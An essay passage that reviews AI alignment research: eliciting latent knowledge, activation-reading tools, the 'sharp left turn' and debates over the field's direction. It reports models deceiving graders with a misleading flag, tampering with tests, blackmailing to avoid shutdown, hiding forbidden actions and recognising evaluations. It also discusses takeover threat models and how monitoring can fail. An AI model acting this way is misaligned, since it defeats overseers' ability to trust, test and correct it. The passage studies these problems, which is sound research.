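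Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised and proved part of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world. They consider training that does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly on the training distributions. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside those distributions, such training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator, as with the ten mislabelled photographs.

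The proof assumes that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so the difficulty remains even when their ontologies match perfectly. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. The theorem doesn't rule out ARC's penalties, because they select reporters partly by how those reporters compute their answers. It also shows only that the bad agent is possible. Similarly, programs that recognise cats mostly work, even though no finite set of photographs guarantees what they will do with a new one.

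### Worst case or average case

The breaker may pick any world that isn't contradictory, however unlikely, so a proposal that would work for 99 of every 100 networks that training might produce still fails. This is largely why ELK looks like a conceptual problem. Researchers can experiment only on networks they have trained, but a proposal must work for every network they could train, and only an argument can show that it does.

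Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for such a demanding standard. A method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because a researcher can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Almost five years later, Friedl and colleagues offer no solution and hope that others will propose some. ARC's research has moved towards heuristic arguments, a mathematical approach to explaining what a network does.

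Critics would rather know how often a method works on the networks developers actually build. Christiano and colleagues report that many machine-learning researchers distrust theoretical alignment work because it lacks good feedback. They found two views among people who expect alignment to go well. Some think a reporter trained on easy questions will probably answer hard ones honestly, and that the strange mismatches in the counterexamples will never come up. Others accept that ELK will be hard for superintelligent systems but expect weaker systems, whose work people can still check, to help solve it first. Wentworth disagrees in *The Field of AI Alignment*, where he lists adding an assumption that simplifies ELK as one way people rationalise flinching from its core. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what he complains about is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems.

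Whether an average-case standard is reasonable depends on what it averages over. A reporter that is right about most plans can still be dangerous, because the system searches for the plan the reporter rates highest, and that may be one of the few it gets wrong, as with the judge of a million plans. It is safer to average over training runs. If 99 runs in 100 produced a direct translator, most developers would consider that a great success, although it would not satisfy ARC. Whether training tends to produce direct translators is an empirical question, and experiments have begun to test parts of it.

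### Probes and planted secrets

According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction by the research group EleutherAI to its project on the topic, the most common way to find out what a model knows is to ask it in some form. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, doesn't rely on the model's answer. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed in statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. They can then use the probe in cases where the model's output is false.

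But the labels come from people, so the probe may have found a feature for "people believe this" instead of "this is true". The two features agree on every statement that people label correctly. Some probes use no labels and look for a feature that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. This doesn't distinguish the two features either, because people's beliefs can be consistent but false. For example, a person watching the faked footage might give 0.99 to "the diamond is in the vault" and 0.01 to its negation.

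Another approach is to plant the knowledge, so that researchers know what they are looking for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. Another followed encoded instructions. The third tailored its advice to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the gender when asked. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret, with or without various tools.

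When the auditor put direct questions to the models, methods that only choose the input text and read the output succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read activations helped less in those two settings, and almost nothing worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. They also found in an earlier version that the activation-reading tools looked unrealistically good, because training on little besides the secret had left traces of it everywhere. Mixing ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data removed that advantage.

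Eliciting a planted secret is easier than solving the vault problem in two ways. A word or a gender is already a human concept, so it doesn't need translating from the model's ontology into a human one. The models had also learned to withhold the secret mainly when speaking as an assistant, which left other ways to elicit it. A human simulator in the vault gives the same answer however anyone asks, because it reports what a person would believe rather than withholding a fact.

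### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a language model to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The million or so training examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and guessing the words just before or after the activations. None of the examples came from secret-keeping models, but the oracles generalised to them to some extent. They identified the secret word only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations, and scored 59% against 52% on the encoded instruction. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and notes that an activation can contain information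 that an oracle can't put into words.

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need such questions. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. The Anthropic autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

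In one result that closely resembles the vault, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put a flag in its script stating that it had not. Its visible output did not mention this, but the verbaliser's text described the flag as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. In another experiment, the verbaliser's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned any suspicion. The comparable rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%.

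Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure responded as expected when they rewrote the evaluations to look more realistic. It fell or stayed the same. They also gave autoencoders to AI agents auditing a model that its makers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in its own reward system. Agents with an autoencoder could find this root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the texts that the autoencoders produce also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a historical source that appeared nowhere in the passage.

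The reward depends on reconstruction and does not require the text to be true. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer 2026 session of the MATS research-training programme, tested how much this matters. Verbalisers normally begin by imitating another model's guesses about what an activation contains. The project initially trained one verbaliser on sensible guesses and another on deliberately false ones. After full training, the autoencoder that started with sensible guesses explained 70% of the variance, and the one that started with false guesses explained 68%. A judge model rated 7.6% of the first verbaliser's claims as plausible, but only 0.7% of the second's.

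The two verbalisers clearly resemble ARC's two reporters, because their training scores were nearly equal but their accuracy differed tenfold. But neither verbaliser was at all reliable, and both usually got the last word of the text right, which may be enough for most of the reconstruction. The experiment also used a small model and little data. Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 did much better. 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were judged plausible.

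Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported detail. To address this, they trained the explainer to write text that distinguishes between whole distributions of possible activations rather than recovers a single one. This kept the gains in usefulness and curbed the growth of false detail in three model families.

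In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring latent knowledge. They chose attributes that a model might use to predict text but would be bad at stating: the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for each attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or only verbalisations of four to eight of its own activations from reading that text. The model did better with the verbalisations for almost every wording, so the verbalisations brought out information that asking about the text directly did not.

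Their attempt to reduce false claims runs into ARC's original difficulty. In a short final stage of training, a judge model rewards claims it can verify and penalises claims it can show to be false. This substantially improved accuracy on checkable claims, but it is the strategy ARC began with, which was to train on what the judge can check and hope that honesty carries over to the rest. Extending the ordinary training also made the verbalisations worse at revealing a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving. Anthropic already uses related tools to monitor its models, although Jack Lindsey, in a December 2026 update from its interpretability team, does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

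In all these experiments, somebody already knew the answer. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could identify a book's period or a writer's native language far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A test closer to the vault would need facts that a model relies on, that no person or other model could work out from the same inputs, and that become known later.

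## Whether current methods can reach these problems

Developers can train and test a model only in situations where its misbehaviour would be tolerable, but they also need it to behave well in situations where an AI that went rogue could actually succeed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these "dangerous inputs". The truth of premise 2, that more of the current methods will not be enough, depends largely on how well good behaviour carries over from the training and testing situations to the dangerous ones.

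### The hard bits

In July 2022, Soares went through about a dozen alignment plans and concluded that most of them miss what he calls the hard bits. His main worry is the "sharp left turn", his term for the moment when an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment. He explains in a companion essay that he expects some AI to eventually master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them, much as humans reached the moon without evolving to build rockets. He argues that systems can learn to think accurately from many different tasks, so systems with different training should all end up reasoning well. But good reasoning serves almost any goal, and he sees nothing comparable that pushes a system towards the goal its developers intended.

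He imagines a company that trains AIs in video games. The AIs pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters switch them off, and answer moral questions correctly, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one of the AIs starts to generalise far beyond its games. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with whatever goal it has, but it is no longer willing to be switched off, because it can't achieve much while off.

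The main evidence for this is human evolution. As Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in 2014, people know what natural selection favoured and still use contraceptives. But that is a single case, and AI training may differ from it in an important way. No ape had a concept of genetic fitness for selection to work with, whereas a language model has read a great deal about honesty before anyone trains it to be honest. Soares grants that developers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can see the problem coming.

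One plan Soares criticises, which he associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at making diamond, and that truth is a harder target because it depends on what the system's words lead people to believe. He had not heard a good reason why truthfulness would survive the turn when other goals don't.

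Another plan is to train an ELK reporter alongside the AI, so that developers can spot deceptive thoughts early and train them away. Soares attributes this plan to an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, named after a real alignment researcher. Soares replies that the AI may gain abilities by some route other than training, as people got much of their knowledge from culture rather than from their genes, and more training may then be too slow to correct it. The reporter may also stop understanding the AI. Soares compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, where a scanner that interprets the visual cortex well might fail once the animals start doing topology. A reporter that did keep up would itself have to be very capable, so developers would again face the problem of keeping a capable AI truthful.

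Soares wrote both sides of these two dialogues, and says he is probably misunderstanding the plans in important ways. His objection to the reporter also depends on where new abilities come from. So far, language models have gained most of their abilities from pre-training and reinforcement learning, so developers have a chance to train for good behaviour at the same time. Agents that keep notes and write their own tools are a partial exception.

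Soares predicts "death by problem not assailed" because hardly anyone is working on the problem, not because he thinks it is extraordinarily hard. He approves of Wentworth's search for concepts that any capable mind would share, because it would solve a large part of the problem if it worked, but he doubts that it will. He guessed that other theoretical work supported by MIRI would take a century at the pace of the previous decade. These views support trying many new paradigms more than they support any particular one. Soares says he would start to feel hopeful about a hundred largely unrelated agendas, even if he doubted each of them.

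### Irving's case for a few new ideas

Irving's two worlds, Adversaria and Basinland, differ on the point Soares raises. In Basinland, something pulls a system towards good behaviour once training has brought it close enough. (Soares considers a similar suggestion and replies that people would still need to know how to aim, even at a wide target.) According to *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, people in Adversaria would need a far deeper understanding of intelligence, while an engineering mindset could succeed in Basinland. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible in Adversaria. Which world we get may also depend on how developers train and deploy their systems, so it may not be settled yet.

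Irving borrowed the idea of possible worlds from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which problems are hard for computers. In one, hardly any encryption is safe, while in another, strangers can communicate securely over a public line. Impagliazzo wanted to identify the questions that separate the worlds rather than guess which is ours. For alignment, Irving and Lau suggest asking which kinds of training produce robust alignment and whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. They admit that such questions may still be too vague for any one answer to decide the matter.

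The claim that a few ideas might be enough also comes from theoretical computer science. Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Now anyone can use the product of two large prime numbers to encrypt a message, and only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it, because recovering them from the product can take impractically long. Irving and Lau's other example is the PCP theorem, which says roughly that a proof can be rewritten so that a checker who reads a few random symbols will probably catch any mistake. This lets a weak checker supervise a much stronger prover, which is close to what alignment needs.

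These examples may make alignment look easier than it is. Cryptographers knew from the start that they wanted a message that the recipient could read and an eavesdropper couldn't. Alignment researchers often have no such definition of what they want, and Irving and Lau urge them to write their problems down in the languages of other disciplines. Theoretical computer science also has famous unsolved problems, such as P versus NP, which has been open since 1971.

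Irving and Lau don't expect any single idea to be enough. For example, AIs that debate each other under human supervision could still learn shortcuts that generalise badly, and catching those may require looking inside the network. They name several candidate methods for this, including one from physics and ARC's heuristic arguments. They think that even if none of this works, good evidence of why alignment is hard would help governments and companies decide how much time they need.

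### The case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano made the case for prosaic alignment in November 2016. He started from the possibility that someone would build "prosaic" AGI, which could do what people do without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had already done surprisingly well, so he put the chance at more than 10%, which looks very cautious ten years later.

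He did not think anyone knew how to align such a system. He imagined using reinforcement learning to create an automated company that maximises profit. While the company is weak, its shareholders collect the money and the law restrains it. A far more powerful one might manipulate governments and escape its owners' control. Profit is easy to calculate, so developers can train on it, but they have no formula for what the owners really want.

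Christiano argued against waiting to see what advanced AI looks like before trying to align it. He thought that researchers would learn little by waiting, since by assumption no great insight was on the way, and that there was a limit to what they could gain. If the most likely design has a probability of one in four, researchers who prepare for it now have the same chance of doing relevant work, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth about ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and an early arrival would make prosaic AGI more likely.

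Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, because the claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Strong evidence that it is infeasible would also be valuable, since it would give developers a reason to coordinate instead of hoping to catch up later.

This argument contradicts only part of premise 2. Christiano accepted that researchers needed good ideas before they would know which experiments to run, but he denied that those ideas had to include a new account of intelligence. RLHF, which he helped create, was a good idea that did not include one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gives broader reasons for optimism: many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible, and if one safeguard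 against catastrophe fails, another may work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks rather than sophisticated theory. He expected alignment to go the same way, so he was sceptical of both MIRI's decision theory and ARC's mathematics. He was also unimpressed by the AI companies' plan to push RLHF as far as it would go and then get AIs to help with the rest, which he thought might work but should be a backup. He wanted to bring many more excellent machine-learning researchers into alignment, since he estimated that about 300 people were working on it, compared with at least 100,000 on machine learning.

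His history of deep learning seems broadly right, but it may be a poor guide to alignment. Experiments improve capabilities quickly because anyone can see whether a new design predicts text better or wins more games. But in the vault problem, an honest reporter and a dishonest one get the same score. Aschenbrenner proposed using conceptual thinking to find methods that might work without human supervision, then testing them on current models. One example was a method for detecting whether a model is honest without using human labels, although probes of this kind can detect what people believe rather than what is true.

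Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has defended current methods more recently. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls that when companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, it wasn't obvious that models would stay aligned, because this training might teach them to pursue goals of their own and hide them. Early signs were bad, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampering with test cases and OpenAI's o3 lying a lot. Leike nevertheless thinks that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his caution that it has not been solved yet. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that international coordination and heavy investment could cut existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If he is right, the field may mainly lack effort rather than concepts.

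### How far alignment training carries over

In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models from several developers sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When given tools and a strong goal, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, which probably included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

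Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then used three tests to measure how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime when given the chance. Sonnet 4 could not have learned about the blackmail test in pre-training, because Anthropic published the test afterwards.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of bad behaviour |
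|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little. To get more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions when generating the examples and removed those instructions before training. They also trained on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This data still worked about as well as the largest set of examples, with a twenty-eighth of the text.

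For premise 2, the results outside the three tests matter more. In a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

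So alignment training can generalise to quite different situations, and this took no new theory of minds or values. But these experiments don't test whether alignment survives a large gain in capability. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but they tested this only with training environments aimed at harmlessness. They also say that their methods would not stop a model learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Soares's argument gives more reason to worry about training that rewards success at long, difficult tasks than about training for harmlessness.

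In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a result that could support either side. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on the specification. This gives developers another way to steer what a model learns. It also means that examples of good behaviour don't determine which values a model learns from them, much as Soares would expect.

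Low scores on misalignment tests can also make a model look more aligned than it is. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

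Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found training that failed to carry over. They also acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their better methods work. Anthropic apparently has some methods that generalise well, but can't reliably predict which ones will.

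Lindsey's update also explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that should help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In 2022, Soares thought interpretability would solve the hard bits only if it became good enough to understand and redirect an alien mind, and he complained that researchers were aiming lower. Both teams now deliberately aim lower. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor.

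### What the evidence can say about stronger models

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work with less human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, The News International, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes the decision to deception. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Defenders of current methods can point out that the tests caught the problem, while critics can reply that a leading company using those methods still produced a model too deceptive to release. A failed test doesn't show whether the remedy is a new concept or better training data.

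Christiano has become much more alarmed. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals run the world and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), which is much the same problem as the profit-maximising company.

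This does not mean that Christiano now accepts premise 2. In 2016 he already thought that prosaic AGI would be dangerous if alignment research made little progress. Gibbs reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026) that Christiano spoke of the need to be able to slow or stop AI development. Someone who expects a takeover within three years also has less reason to rely on a theory that might take decades to develop.

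Soares said in advance that good results on current models would not reassure him. He expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the sharp left turn, and he would not count correct answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AIs that pass certain levels of capability without the turn, but he couldn't say which levels. This makes his view hard to test, and he concedes that it is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late.

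Researchers who are more positive about current models are cautious too. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks most of them are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what the median human would want, he would probably pick what Claude would want. But he is very worried about future models. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem and don't know whether their methods will keep working.

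If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could still fail 300 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tasks resemble the tests. Carlsmith's dangerous inputs don't, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take control. A model may behave well in every test because it has good motives or because it couldn't get away with anything worse. Developers can try to close the gap between tests and dangerous inputs gradually, by testing each model before they build a slightly stronger one. That will work if alignment gets worse slowly and visibly as models improve, but Soares expects alignment to fail suddenly after a run of good results.

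## Why machine-learning researchers are said to avoid the hard problems

Soares complained in 2022 that hardly anyone was working on the hard bits of alignment. In December 2024 Wentworth tried to explain why in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place. The postmortem is the fullest statement of premise 3, the claim that people trained in machine learning are unlikely to produce the missing concepts. It is also rude, and Wentworth apologises in advance to the researchers he criticises and admits that he is treating them like children while the grown-ups talk.

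He calls their mistake streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks alignment researchers mostly choose easy problems over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He takes this claim as given, because he says a proper argument would take hundreds of pages, and refers doubters to Soares's essay and a series of his own. He thinks the field got this way because people who attempt hard problems drop out, newcomers recoil from those problems, and most recruits aren't skilled enough to work on anything but easy ones.

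Even if all of that is true, streetlighting may not be a mistake. One commenter on the essay sympathised with the drunk, who at least has a chance if the keys happen to be in the light. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the streetlight and an 80% chance that they are in the park, and that searching the right place finds them 90% of the time in the light but 5% of the time in the dark. Searching under the streetlight then succeeds 18% of the time, and searching the park 4%. In the joke, the drunk knows he lost his keys in the park, so the chance that they are under the streetlight is zero. Much of the disagreement over the essay is about how high that chance is in alignment research.

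Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, regards much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting as a sensible preference for tractable problems, which does harm only when people forget to ask whether a problem is relevant. He scored Wentworth's essay −4 in LessWrong's annual review of old posts, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* lists his review among the particularly interesting ones. Theorists don't agree on which problems are the core ones, so a researcher who refuses to switch problems may spend years on the wrong one. Kwa guesses that this has harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting has. His example is decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which by his rough recollection once took about 30% of researchers' time. As he understands it, MIRI, an organisation of theorists, worked on decision theory partly because it was the problem they could best hire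 for, which would mean that theorists also chose a problem partly for convenience.

### Who stays in the field

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation. He imagines Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and get short grants. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He has some toy results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

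An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, a person working on the hard problem has a 20% chance of producing visible output, compared with 80% for someone on the easy problem. Funders renew the grants of those who produced output that year, and everyone else leaves.

| Expected numbers | Hard problem | Easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
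|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one funding round | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| After two | 2 | 32 | 94% |
| After three | 0.4 | 25.6 | 98% |

This calculation leaves out how valuable each problem is, so researchers end up working on the easy one whether the hard one decides humanity's fate or is worthless. Their choice is therefore no evidence that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth concedes that under his model the easy things may well be the right ones to work on.

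The calculation doesn't depend on anyone's discipline either. If the newcomers were 100 excellent physicists, with yearly chances of 50% on the hard problem and 95% on the easy one, about 6 would remain on the hard problem after three rounds and 43 on the easy one. Many more of them would survive, but 87% of the survivors would still be on the easy problem. Greater ability stops the drift only if it makes visible output at least as likely on the hard problem as on the easy one.

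Changing the funding rule has a larger effect. Suppose funders wait three years before judging the original newcomers, then keep anyone who has had at least one visible result. About 24 people stay on the hard problem and nearly 50 on the easy one, so a third of the field still works on the hard problem, rather than 2%. Kwa would rather fix incentives of this kind than recruit cleverer people. He suggests paying researchers more when their results are hard to show, and rewarding plans that at least try to work for superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that if good work shows no visible results for years, funders can't easily tell who is doing it.

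Some testimony suggests that people like Alice exist. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one person describes spending months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and burning out after each of several attempts. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards less ambitious goals, a change that selection would also favour whether or not it was wise. Kwa approves of a similar decision by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that gave up interpretability because explaining enough of a model's thinking looked too hard and other plans looked viable.

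Wentworth also describes how a company selects among theories of alignment. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build general AI, but also needs a safety strategy, consults two respected thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's view, loosely interpreted, permits racing, so the company adopts it, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing. Kwa, who dislikes most of the essay, agrees that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. But these incentives come from the employer, and would affect a philosopher there as much as an engineer.

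Leo Gao, an AI researcher, raised a different objection. He argued that most work in every field is poor, often predictably so, but that a few people do good work anyway. Gao thinks at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are useless for building general AI, yet the field has made alarmingly fast progress. Wentworth replied that in alignment, even the most popular work is poor. Gao answered that this had also been true of machine learning, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws (which describe how models improve with size) when it came out.

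Gao then suggested interpretability as alignment work that might turn out the same way, and Wentworth largely agreed. He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He also thinks interpretability's culture is quite different from that of prosaic alignment. But many of the people doing this work are machine-learning researchers, some at the big AI companies, so interpretability is a large exception to premise 3.

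### The blank wall

According to Wentworth, newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them, so selection can't be the full explanation. His example is Carol, who is starting to understand ELK. She notices that if somebody tampers with the sensors, the people training the system may never find out that anything went wrong, so they can't learn from their mistakes. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the core of ELK. She can't see how to start on it, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

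Carol comes up with reasons for her work afterwards. She may say that she is aiming for useful marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most commonly, Wentworth says, she doesn't think about whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as though it is. If someone argues her out of one reason, she finds another.

His evidence for this is thin. He mentions a workshop in which participants had to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* at the first attempt. Apparently they reliably added an assumption and then claimed that the level was impossible without it. A commenter who teaches people how to think reports deliberately trying to bring students to the blank wall, recognises it when they go quiet, and takes the silence as a sign that real thinking has started. If people flinch at puzzle games, the habit has little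 to do with machine learning, and a philosopher or physicist with no idea where to start would presumably flinch too.

It is also hard to tell whether a researcher working on an easier problem is avoiding the hard one or working toward it. Kwa points out that adding an assumption and solving an easier version first are standard ways to attack a difficult problem, as long as one eventually gets to the hard version. The ELK problem began this way, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately set aside human values and the nature of agency. Wentworth would need to show that people like Carol rarely return to the hard problem. Following a group of newcomers for a few years could test this, but his essay has no such data.

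Another reviewer liked the flinching model and gave the essay +4, but doubted that researchers need to confront the problem. On this view, people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without trying to "solve the problem", and the field should aim for deep scientific understanding. The history of electricity gives this view some support, since attempts to bottle electricity as a fluid ended up settling much of a dispute about fundamentals. But a curious researcher may take decades to reach the part that matters, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

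### The level of a physics postdoc

Wentworth does think some people, most notably physicists, can see ways to start on the hard problems. He blames the shortage of such people on student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By his account, these clubs have been the main way into alignment in recent years, and they attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates from fairly typical universities. He thinks the work requires someone at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", a physicist with a doctorate and a temporary research post. The credential itself doesn't matter, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree.

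Wentworth adds in parentheses that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, "including ML these days", doesn't give people comparable general skill. The essay contains little else about machine-learning training in particular, and he gives no evidence for this claim. One commenter asked, in a single word, about mathematics.

His explanation in the comments is more persuasive. He chose physicists less for their intelligence than for the amount of applied mathematics they know. He says people usually start making progress when they notice that a problem resembles one they know and borrow the tools that worked there. He was replying to a commenter who thought the rare quality was a willingness to remain confused, and who cited Darwin and Einstein, who both went years without publishable results on their main question. Physics training may provide the tools, but there is no obvious reason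 it would also make people that patient.

Kwa says the essay is wrong about the background of trainees at MATS, the research-training programme, and cites Ryan Kidd of MATS as having pointed out that the stereotypical participant is now a physics PhD or an experienced technical professional. Wentworth still believes that most of the field is streetlighting. If both are right, many people near Wentworth's skill threshold have joined the field and still chosen easy problems, which suggests that a lack of skill was never the main cause. Wentworth could reply that a new PhD is not yet a postdoc, or that MATS itself steers people towards easy problems. A physics doctoral student in the comments was eager to help but worried that applying to MATS would lead to such steering.

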